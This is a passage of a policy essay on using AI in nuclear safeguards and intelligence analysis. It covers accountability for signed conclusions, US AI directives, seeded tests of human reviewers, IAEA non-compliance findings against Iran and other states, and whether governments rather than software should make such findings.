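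#### Signing off and reopening

Sign-off should come after the review, when the analyst can still withdraw. For any conclusion that might lead to an accusation, an inspectorate could also adopt a rule from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, although the Act does not cover national security or bind the IAEA. The rule generally bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it.

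A fully automated report has nobody to sign it in this sense. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes one that the agency announced in April. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said people would keep making the important decisions. That leaves open who is responsible for a report that influences such a decision. An official could sign for having released it, but could not honestly sign for its reasoning without redoing much of the work.

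An inspectorate should reopen a signed conclusion when a source withdraws a statement, when engineers find a fault in the software, or when new data contradict a fact on which the conclusion depends. Requiring new evidence or a specific fault keeps an accused state from repeatedly demanding reviews. Someone other than the original signatory should decide within a set time, and everyone who received the old version should receive the correction. In 2002 the Pentagon's human intelligence branch declared one of its Iraqi sources a fabricator but left the source's report in circulation.

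If engineers discover that one release of a camera model failed to detect a new type of cask, the inspectorate can use the version record to find every conclusion that relied on that release. Without the record, it would have to recheck all its conclusions or none.

This paperwork can become an end in itself. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* warns that American analytic standards risk turning into a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". The record of a routine camera alarm needs only the clip, the software version and a reason. The full file is for conclusions that could lead to an accusation, or to formally clearing a state that others have raised doubts about.

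### American rules in late 2026

The United States has published more rules on AI in intelligence than most governments, but it is unclear which still apply. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 and a companion framework. The framework required agencies to warn readers when circulating analysis based solely on AI output. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance".

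The new memorandum has no equivalent warning rule. It required officials to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September, and to keep it close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. The government does not appear to have published that policy. A classified annex was due by the same date, so some of the rules may be secret.

ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505, 2025) contains the most detailed public rules for analysts. It makes intelligence staff responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace its recommendations. Readers must be told when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance through a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Agencies must audit their AI periodically, list their models in a central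 registry and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable.

ICD 505 dates from 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. His administration made technical amendments and left it in place. But the directive requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards from the 2024 framework, which no longer exists. The June 2026 memorandum does not specify whether "associated guidance" includes the directive. The directive also cites statutes as its authority, so it does not rest on the 2024 memorandum alone. Until the government clarifies whether the directive still applies, an analyst would be prudent to follow it.

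Apart from its section on risk management, the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, so its duty to tell readers does not cover a finding from a free chatbot used this way. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot in the ship case was a commercial or a government product. A separate standard from December 2024 partly fills the gap in the directive. Federal News Network reported that it covers how agencies should cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services.

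Some duties come from Congress and remain in force when the president changes. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* reproduces a law requiring intelligence agencies' AI policies to cover audit documentation and the tracking of linked systems when a model changes. ICD 505 adds a requirement for 30 days' notice of planned changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work.

EPIC, an American privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the June memorandum pays "lip service" to rights. Nguyen and Horowitz give separate, more favourable readings in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz sees more continuity than change and approves of making commanders accountable, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. The memorandum places accountability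 with commanders and agency heads, which is the opposite of a crumple zone, but that passage concerns civil liberties and lawful use and does not address whether an analytic conclusion is sound.

Exceptions to rules on AI may matter as much as the rules. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI policy, including the bans, if the waiver is lawful and the reasons are documented. The policy covers the department's intelligence staff. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite AI results.

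### Measuring whether reviewers are in control

A rule that staff must be able to reject a result does not show that they do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that reviewers were trained and that a stop button exists, which takes little effort but may certify oversight that does not work. An experiment can measure whether reviewers notice bad results and override them, but it needs specialists, and its findings may not apply to another task. The paper suggests combining the two. The June 2026 memorandum orders standard methods for testing AI systems, but none for testing the people who review their output.

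The most direct experiment is a seeded test, in which someone secretly places a case with a known answer in the normal workflow. Airport security does this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a supervisor plants 40 errors over a year among the results that one reviewer checks, and the reviewer catches 26, the catch rate is 65 per cent.

With only 40 cases, luck has a large effect on the score. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 40), or about 7.5 percentage points, so two standard errors either side give a range of 50 to 80 per cent. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives a 95 per cent range of about 50 to 78. A reviewer who catches 30 of 40 the next year has not necessarily improved. Narrowing the range to 5 points either side would take about 350 planted errors, roughly what a team of nine reviews in a year, so an inspectorate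 can judge the team in that time but not an individual. Managers should therefore not use the scores to punish people, because that would create another crumple zone.

The total can hide differences between types of error. Suppose the planted errors were 20 wrong labels and 20 events that the software had left unmarked, and the reviewer caught 18 of the wrong labels but only 8 of the unmarked events. Better training in rejecting labels would then help little, and the reviewer would need time to search the unmarked footage.

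A catch rate also helps to estimate how many real errors a reviewer missed. If the same reviewer rightly rejected 13 of 200 real drafts, and catches real errors as often as planted ones, there were about 13 ÷ 0.65 = 20 errors, and the reviewer missed 7. With the range of 50 to 78 per cent, the reviewer missed between 4 and 13. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, in which case the reviewer missed more.

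#### When nobody says no

A rejection rate near zero is a warning sign because even good software makes mistakes. If earlier checks show that 2 per cent of a program's labels are wrong, the chance that 300 labels in a row are all correct is 0.98 to the power of 300, or about 0.2 per cent. A reviewer who accepted all 300 has almost certainly accepted at least one error. The software may have improved since those checks, and seeded tests can show whether it has. A reviewer who catches most planted errors but rejects few real results probably has good software.

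With alarms, a careful reviewer may disagree with the system most of the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, about 50 of 52 alarms were false. A careless reviewer who dismissed all 52 would be right 96 per cent of the time but find no breaches. Supervisors therefore have to plant some genuine-looking breaches as well as some false results.

The next table compares seeded tests with the other measures.

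| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests | How many errors reviewers catch | Planted errors may be too easy | Preparing cases and removing them afterwards |
| Random sample of unflagged cases | Whether the software regularly misses something | It will probably not contain a single rare breach | Reviewers' time |
| Red team | Whether a clever opponent could deceive the whole process | One success or failure is not an error rate | Skilled staff |
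| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the software | The right rate depends on how good the software is | Almost none |
| Rate of later reversal | Which signed conclusions turned out wrong | It counts only errors that came to light | Years of waiting |

A red team plays the part of a state that wants to cheat. It might change the lighting in a mock fuel store, or publish web pages for a fake supplier and see whether they end up in a draft. It can also test the organisation by sending a reviewer a conclusion with a missing source an hour before a deadline. If the reviewer refuses to sign and a manager signs instead without comment, the reviewer's formal power to refuse has no practical effect.

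A reversal rate of zero may mean that an inspectorate's conclusions are all correct, but more often it means that nobody has re-examined them. An inspectorate could make this figure useful by reopening a random sample of signed conclusions each year, whether or not anyone has complained.

### Secrecy and planted evidence

Outsiders could judge these tests more impartially than the inspectorate, but they can seldom see the files. The IAEA promises states that it will protect the information they supply, and an auditor from one state would be reading another's confidential information. National agencies protect their sources for similar reasons. Publishing only the results also has a drawback, since a would-be cheat could learn from a catch rate of 65 per cent that the reviewers miss about a third of errors.

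Internal auditors who report to somebody outside the safeguards department could see everything, but they would have the same employer as the people they audit. National governments can use cleared inspectors or parliamentary committees, and Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent evaluation by law. Outside experts could also watch analysts work through a complete file on an invented state such as Calder. This would show the process without exposing real data, but analysts who know they are being watched will be unusually careful.

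An inspectorate can also protect its records against later tampering. When the analyst signs, software computes a short code called a hash from the whole file, and the inspectorate deposits the code with an outside body. Changing a single character in the file would produce a different code. The check costs almost nothing and reveals no secrets, but it proves only that the file is unaltered, not that the analysis is sound.

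Planted cases can end up among real evidence, as NORAD's simulated attack did in 1979. In an inspectorate, a colleague might quote a planted purchase record in another evaluation, or an engineer might train the next model on it. If a state discovered invented evidence against it in the IAEA's files, the damage to the agency's credibility could last for years.

It is safest never to plant evidence about a real state in a live evaluation. Test designers can instead use closed cases, mock facilities or invented suppliers in a copy of the review system that cannot send anything out. But analysts may recognise these cases, and reviewers who notice a test will perform better than usual. If a test has to run in the live system, as with camera clips, two people outside the review team should keep a register of what they planted. The software should reveal each test as soon as the reviewer has answered,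 as airport screening systems do, and nobody should be able to close a month's file until the register shows that every planted clip has been removed.

Reviewing 40 planted errors at ten minutes each takes a reviewer less than seven hours a year. But if each convincing case takes half a day to build, one reviewer's tests take 20 working days to prepare, so an inspectorate will want to reuse cases across a team and replace them before people begin to talk about them.

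## Making the formal finding

An analyst who signs a conclusion is accountable for the evidence behind it, but the IAEA's Board of Governors makes the formal finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The Board's 35 members are governments with allies, rivals and trade to consider, and the legal texts give them a good deal of discretion.

### From the inspectors to the Board

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board can cut the agency's assistance and ask for nuclear materials back. The agency can also suspend the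 state's membership rights.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this process clear, straightforward and automatic in theory, but in practice people use discretion at several points. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) notes that the Board's rules of procedure largely let the director general decide what to bring to a meeting. The Board can then judge that the circumstances do not warrant a finding of noncompliance. If it makes one, it must report the state to the Security Council, but the Statute sets no deadline.

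Each state's safeguards agreement adds to the Statute. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have agreements based on a 1972 model, known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 18 of the model, the Board can demand any action by the state that is "essential and urgent" for verification. Under paragraph 19, if the agency cannot confirm that all of a state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, the Board may report the state without proof of a diversion.

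According to *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022), a study of the negotiating record, the negotiators wrote paragraph 19 this way because they doubted that the agency could ever prove a diversion. Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, but the Board cannot just assume that an unknown purpose is military. Carlson thinks the Board should apply the usual standard in international fact-finding, the balance of probabilities, which means that diversion must be more likely than not. A government that fears false accusations more than missed breaches would want a higher probability.

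Paragraph 19 also protects the accused state. The Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have already provided, and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide further assurance. If a state has failed to declare something, Carlson thinks the Board should initially suspect that the failure was part of a diversion, and the state should have to show otherwise. A state that refuses to cooperate can be in non-compliance for that reason alone.

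Neither "diversion" nor "non-compliance" has an agreed definition. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, presumes that governments deliberately left the terms undefined to handle unusual cases. Carlson reads non-compliance as a *material* breach, serious enough to concern the Security Council. The IAEA's glossary, which has no legal status, defines it as any violation of a safeguards agreement.

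### Cases with different outcomes

| State and date | What it had failed to declare | What it did next | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, March 2004 | A nuclear weapons programme | Admitted it and opened its sites | Non-compliance, reported to the Security Council "for information purposes only" |
| South Korea, November 2004 | Experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium | Told the agency itself and gave access | No finding |
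| Egypt, 2005 | Imported uranium and experiments on irradiated uranium and thorium | Cooperated and made corrections | No finding |
| Iran, September 2005 | Centrifuge tests and other uranium work over many years | Suspended enrichment-related work, then resumed part of it | Non-compliance, reported in February 2006 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Nuclear material and activities at three sites | Gave explanations that the agency did not find credible | Non-compliance, with the report to the Security Council left for later |

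South Korea found its undeclared experiments in June 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, and reported them to the IAEA. It maintained that scientists had worked without the government's knowledge. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that it also lobbied hard against a referral to the Security Council. According to the chairman's conclusion (IAEA, 2004), the Board shared the director general's "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued.

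Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's safeguards department at the time, attributes the outcome partly to politics in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). He recalls that South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, so a referral would have been embarrassing. The Board had also not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse.

Iran's supporters still cite the South Korean case. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) notes that South Korea used 3.5 kilograms of uranium metal in its secret enrichment experiments and Iran used 8 kilograms in the same kind of work. The comparison is accurate but leaves out most of what Iran did. Goldschmidt lists about 400 kilograms each of two other uranium compounds that Iran used in undeclared experiments. Quantity also does not explain the Board's decisions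 well. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, while Iran had tested its first centrifuges with only 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas.

Carlson and Goldschmidt accept the same facts about South Korea and Egypt but disagree about how to classify them. Carlson blames poor training, weak regulators and misunderstandings, and thinks the Board could reasonably be satisfied that neither state had diverted anything. Goldschmidt considers both clear cases of non-compliance because undeclared work had continued for years. He thinks the Board should have found both states non-compliant and reported them for information only, as it did with Libya. His approach has the advantage of classifying similar breaches the same way, and Libya's experience suggests that a finding of non-compliance need not do a state much harm. The United States lifted its sanctions on Libya, which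 joined the Security Council four years later.

The Board had the main facts about Iran nearly two years before it made a finding. In November 2003 the director general reported that Iran had breached its agreement by concealing many of its nuclear activities. But Iran had just promised France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, and the Board held back. In August 2005 Iran broke its promises by resuming the conversion of uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. This prompted the Board to find Iran in non-compliance the following month, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, based on the breaches in the 2003 report. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, after Iran had resumed enrichment research.

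The June 2025 finding followed a six-year inquiry. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran. On 9 June, Grossi reported in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or not answered them credibly. The agency concluded that the places had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

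Three days later the Board adopted the resolution printed in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In it, the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and that the lack of assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. Nineteen governments voted in favour, while Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. DW reported that 11 abstained and two did not vote. Australia's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna argued that failing to act on such a clear case would undermine the Board. Iran called the resolution political.

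The resolution put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. A US official told Axios that this was meant to leave room for diplomacy (*Iran vows new nuclear steps in response to IAEA censure*). Israel attacked Iran the next day. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to the resolution and used it as a justification. The Board had not found that Iran was building a bomb, and Alvira warns that people easily misread non-compliance as proof of a secret weapons programme.

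A year later the agency still could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium. On 10 June 2026 the Board adopted the resolution in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The Board regretted that Iran had not corrected its non-compliance and said it was ready to decide when to send the Article XII.C report, which it had not yet sent.

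### The claim that Palantir's software accused Iran

After Israel's attack, some critics of the IAEA blamed a computer program for the accusation. The investigative journalist Klarenberg did so in an article for The Cradle that ScheerPost republished. The article describes MOSAIC, the agency's safeguards software, as a creation of Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. Klarenberg argues that documents stolen by Israeli intelligence probably corrupted the software's data and set off unjustified inspections, and that the agency's report of 31 May 2025 then gave Israel a pretext for war.

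Parts of this are documented. Klarenberg quotes a 2017 IAEA document that describes MOSAIC as more than 20 software projects, launched in May 2015 at a cost of about €41 million. One handles the data that inspectors record in the field. Another lets analysts search and cross-check information from many sources, including satellite images. Klarenberg also quotes a 2018 Bloomberg report, according to which a Palantir tool was at MOSAIC's analytical core and helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections. The software could therefore influence where inspectors went.

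Klarenberg offers no evidence that the software produced any statement in the May 2025 report. The article also contends that the report presented no new evidence, but Iran complained to the agency that several of the report's claims were new.

The next table sets out the main evidence in the report and Iran's replies. The descriptions of the evidence come from *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) by Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, who wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council. The replies come from *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), by Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna. The two sides draw opposite conclusions but largely agree on what the agency alleged.

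| Evidence | Basis | Iran's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad | Inspectors' samples from 2019 and 2020 | Sabotage probably explains those at Varamin and Turquzabad |
| Uranium missing from the accounts of a Tehran laboratory | Comparison of records and measurements | Nothing is missing, and the agency had the material under seal |
| Containers moved from Varamin to Turquzabad and later removed | Satellite images and analysis of the sites | The image is poor, and workers dismantled the containers at Turquzabad |
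| Explosive tests with neutron detectors at Marivan in 2003 | Photographs and other information, which Iran attributes to Israel | The photographs are unreliable, and the explosions destroyed old munitions |
| Neutron sources for a bomb, made at Lavisan-Shian | The agency's assessment of information it has not published | The agency supplied no documents and had not raised the matter before |

A database search cannot produce uranium particles at a site. Software may have helped analysts connect the sites, but Turquzabad came to public attention in September 2018, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, described it to the UN General Assembly. The suspicion therefore came from the intelligence of a government hostile to Iran, which is a better reason for caution than which software stored it.

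The evidence varies in how well it answers that concern. At three sites the agency collected its own samples, as it should when a tip comes from an interested party. The claims about neutron sources and explosive tests depend more on material that outsiders cannot check. The Board's finding rested mainly on Iran's failure to explain the particles and account for the material, so it would stand without the photographs. Iran's sabotage theory would explain the particles if true, but Iran had offered no proof that convinced the agency.

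The agency does not appear to have disclosed which tools its analysts used on Iran, so outsiders cannot rule out that software shaped their search. A saved record of the searches would let an auditor determine whether it did.

### Fixed criteria or expert judgement

Complaints that the agency judges some states more harshly than others predate MOSAIC, and one answer is to judge every state by the same checklist. The agency came close to this in January 1991, when its Safeguards Criteria took effect. The criteria set out the checks that inspectors had to carry out at each type of plant, and staff also used them to evaluate the results. The goals were numerical, such as detecting the loss of a significant quantity of material within a set time, and a computer could apply most of such a checklist. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues note in *IAEA Safeguards* that the agency gave the criteria to member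 states, which could use them to judge its procedures.

That same year, inspectors discovered Iraq's secret enrichment work. The criteria covered only declared plants, so a state could satisfy them while building a bomb somewhere else. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency must also give assurances that states' declarations are complete.

This led to what the agency has called the State-level concept since its report for 2004. Analysts consider a state as a whole and work out the routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb. For example, a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor could divert some uranium, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate them in the reactor at night and extract the plutonium elsewhere. The agency sets an objective for detecting each step and chooses inspections, samples or research in open sources to meet it. It also considers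 six factors specific to the state, including how well the state cooperates and the agency's experience there.

In 2012 several states objected that nobody had described the concept clearly, and Russia became its most persistent critic. Critics feared that the state-specific factors and information from outside sources, including other governments, would lead the Secretariat to biased and politically motivated conclusions. After long discussions, the General Conference called in 2015 for the agency to apply the concept strictly within existing agreements and to consult each state about its own plan.

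The fear of subjectivity has some basis. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, insist that the agency must rely on objective facts and interpret them without bias. They also conclude that the general characteristics behind the factors "cannot be meaningfully quantified", although some elements can have performance indicators. Evaluators who disagree about how cooperative a state has been therefore cannot settle the question with a number.

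Hibbs and colleagues, whose paper came out of a dialogue between American and Russian experts, raise a related question about how the agency measures the performance of its search for undeclared material. For declared plants, it can express its performance as a probability of detection. They also found that the published documents do not explain in detail how the evaluation groups avoid bias. For 2018 the Secretariat concluded that all nuclear material in 70 states remained in peaceful activities, which meant judging that each state had no undeclared material, even though the agency might not have been able to detect it.

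The State-level concept does need judgement, as its critics say, but returning to the 1991 criteria would bring back the gap that let Iraq hide its programme. The agency can keep fixed rules for counting declared material and publish more about how it reaches its other conclusions. Hibbs and colleagues ask it to explain how it corroborates information from third parties. Doing so would also answer part of Iran's complaint.

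### Making the consequences automatic

Goldschmidt (2008) would leave the technical judgement to experts and limit what governments can do with it afterwards. Any special report by the director general on one state would count as a report of non-compliance unless the director general explicitly stated otherwise. The Security Council would adopt general resolutions before anyone knew which state they would affect. One would require a non-compliant state to suspend enrichment and plutonium separation if it did not cooperate fully. Under another, withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after a finding of non-compliance would count as a threat to peace, and the state would have to give up nuclear equipment it had received under safeguards. Goldschmidt also proposes a temporary protocol to address the limits of the agency's powers in such cases.

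A rule that applies to every state would make findings more consistent, because a government could not shield an ally from it. Deadlines would also prevent delay. In November 2008, Goldschmidt would have given Syria 30 days to admit inspectors to the sites it had closed to them, and would then have ordered a special inspection. The Board did not find Syria in non-compliance until 2011.

In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, Findlay instead recommends creativity and deft statecraft over a rigid formula. He finds that no case has followed the process in the Statute and safeguards agreements, because each posed its own problems. Libya's disarmament might support him, though Goldschmidt can reply that the Board both followed the rule and rewarded Libya.

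Severe automatic consequences put more pressure on whoever makes the decision that triggers them. Goldschmidt doubts that the Secretariat would play down a serious breach, since it would lose its credibility if the truth came out. Governments are less constrained. In June 2025 they withheld the report to the Security Council to protect talks, and if sanctions had followed automatically from the finding, some of the 19 governments that voted for it might not have done so.

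The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained an automatic rule for restoring earlier UN sanctions. Any remaining participant could complain of a serious violation, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful. No veto could block the sanctions under this rule, but the three governments still decided when to use it.

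### When one government makes the finding

The United States can make compliance findings without a vote by other governments. The State Department reports to Congress each year on whether other states are keeping their arms control commitments. In April 2019 Reuters reported that the new edition had caused a dispute with intelligence agencies and some of the department's own officials, who thought the report slanted and politicised the assessments of Iran. The department posted the report on its website, removed it and then put it back. It published a fuller version in August.

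Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know who wrote the disputed passages or why. But the IAEA was reporting at the time that Iran was keeping within the limits of the 2015 deal, and readers could compare the two accounts. They can't check many American findings this way, including the one about Lop Nor, because the evidence is secret. A vote of 35 governments may not produce a better judgement than one ministry would, but it lets people see where the governments disagree.

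### Should people keep the decision?

There is a case against letting a machine make the finding, even though this history may make that sound like an improvement. Its four premises are that treaty terms need interpretation, that the accused must be able to contest the reasons, that someone must answer for the result, and that hidden breaches are too rare to provide enough cases for testing a machine.

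#### Treaty terms need interpretation

Suppose Calder, the invented state, keeps inspectors out of a plant for three weeks because of a chemical leak. The model agreement allows such a delay if the state and the agency promptly make other arrangements. Calder offers a video tour after ten days. Sensors can't measure good faith, so the Board has to decide whether Calder made a sincere effort or used the leak to gain time.

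Negotiators can settle some questions in advance. New START's negotiators agreed how many warheads to count for each bomber, and after that a program could do the sum. This works where drafters can foresee the question and agree on an answer. Governments have left "non-compliance" undefined since 1957, so somebody would have to choose between Carlson's reading and Goldschmidt's before a program could apply the term.

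A language model could make that choice itself. It could read the agreement, the negotiating record and every earlier case, and might well argue for its reading better than most ambassadors. The claim that machines cannot interpret treaties is therefore a poor reason to exclude them, and it will get weaker. Their lack of authority is a more lasting reason. Under the law of treaties, the parties' agreed practice helps to establish what a treaty means, so when they accept the Board's decision about Calder they also help to shape the rule for the next state. A model can predict or recommend that rule, but it can make the rule only if the parties give it the authority to do so.

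#### The accused must be able to contest the reasons

Paragraph 19 entitles the state to a chance to reply. Iran contends that the agency did not fully give it that chance, because the May 2025 report linked sites and materials in ways that inspectors had never discussed with it. If Iran is right, people were responsible for that failure.

AI might explain a finding better than the Board does. It could give its reasons for every step, translate them, and answer a state's objections the same day. Board members can vote without explaining themselves, and the governments that abstained in 2025 did not have to say what they doubted. But a model's account of its reasoning may not describe what produced its answer. Governments' explanations can have the same defect, as when the chairman's conclusion on South Korea mentioned the small quantities of nuclear material and good cooperation, but not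 the talks on North Korea.

The right to reply requires evidence that the accused can see, time to answer, and a decision-maker who will change the result if the answer is good. Neither a secret automated score nor a secret intelligence briefing would meet these requirements. The right therefore does not favour people over machines, and better AI may eventually meet its requirements.

#### Someone must answer for the result

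The best objection to this premise is that people are biased and political, and are seldom held accountable for their decisions. Governments invaded Iraq on the basis of a false judgement. The Board treated South Korea more leniently than Goldschmidt thinks the law allowed. When 35 governments share a decision, each can blame the others.

A machine would not remove the politics, though, because people would still choose its training data, threshold and supplier. The suspicion of Palantir shows how an accused state would respond. The Board has made only seven findings of non-compliance since 1991, two of them against Iran, and it declined to make one for South Korea or Egypt. A program trained on those nine decisions would learn the political judgements in them as well as the law.

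Software could be more useful as a check on the governments. Before a vote, the Secretariat could circulate a comparison showing where the facts of the new case match those of each earlier one. A government that wanted to treat Calder more harshly than South Korea would then have to explain why. The comparison would sort evidence without recommending a conclusion, so it need not cross the line that the IAEA's workshop drew in 2025.

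A government could adopt a machine's finding and answer for that decision, but if it did not examine the finding, it would have to defend sanctions, or a war, with reasons it does not understand. If it examined the result and accepted the reasons, it would have made the finding itself. A parliament can question a minister about the government's vote on a finding, and voters can remove the minister, but neither can hold a program to account in this way.

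This premise would mostly hold even if AI improved, because it does not depend on how accurate the software is. A program that estimated every probability correctly would still leave open how much doubt is acceptable before accusing a state, and who should bear the consequences of a mistake. But the premise does depend on governments accepting that responsibility. If they voted for whatever the software produced, the premise would justify little more than a formality.

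#### Hidden breaches leave too small a record

Seven findings are too few to test a computer program. By the same arithmetic as for North Korea's six tests, a program that got all seven right could still have a miss rate as high as 35 per cent. The sample also leaves out undiscovered weapons programmes, which matter most.

The shortage of cases makes human judgement hard to test too. Nobody has measured how often the Secretariat or the Board misses a breach, and the known misses include Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991. It is unfair to demand proof of reliability from a machine when no human institution has supplied it. The shortage gives no reason to think that people judge better, and only supports not relying on any single judge, human or machine.

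If the agency used one program for some 180 states, a flaw in it could affect every conclusion at once, and a state that obtained a copy could practise against it until nothing raised an alarm. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency found conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired its confidential documents, including questions that inspectors meant to ask. It is harder to practise against thirty-five governments with separate advisers, although the allied intelligence agencies that assessed Iraq were less independent than they seemed because they shared sources.

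Better AI can gradually weaken this premise. AI systems now forecast public events about as well as superforecasters, but that is little evidence of how well they judge hidden ones. Inspections could be a more relevant test. Before each visit to a suspected site, the program and the evaluation group could separately record what they expected inspectors to find, and the agency could compare both predictions with the result. An empty site would not prove that the state was honest, and discoveries would remain rare. But over hundreds of visits, the agency would learn whose predictions were more accurate. If the program's were, governments that rejected its assessment of the facts would owe the others an explanation.
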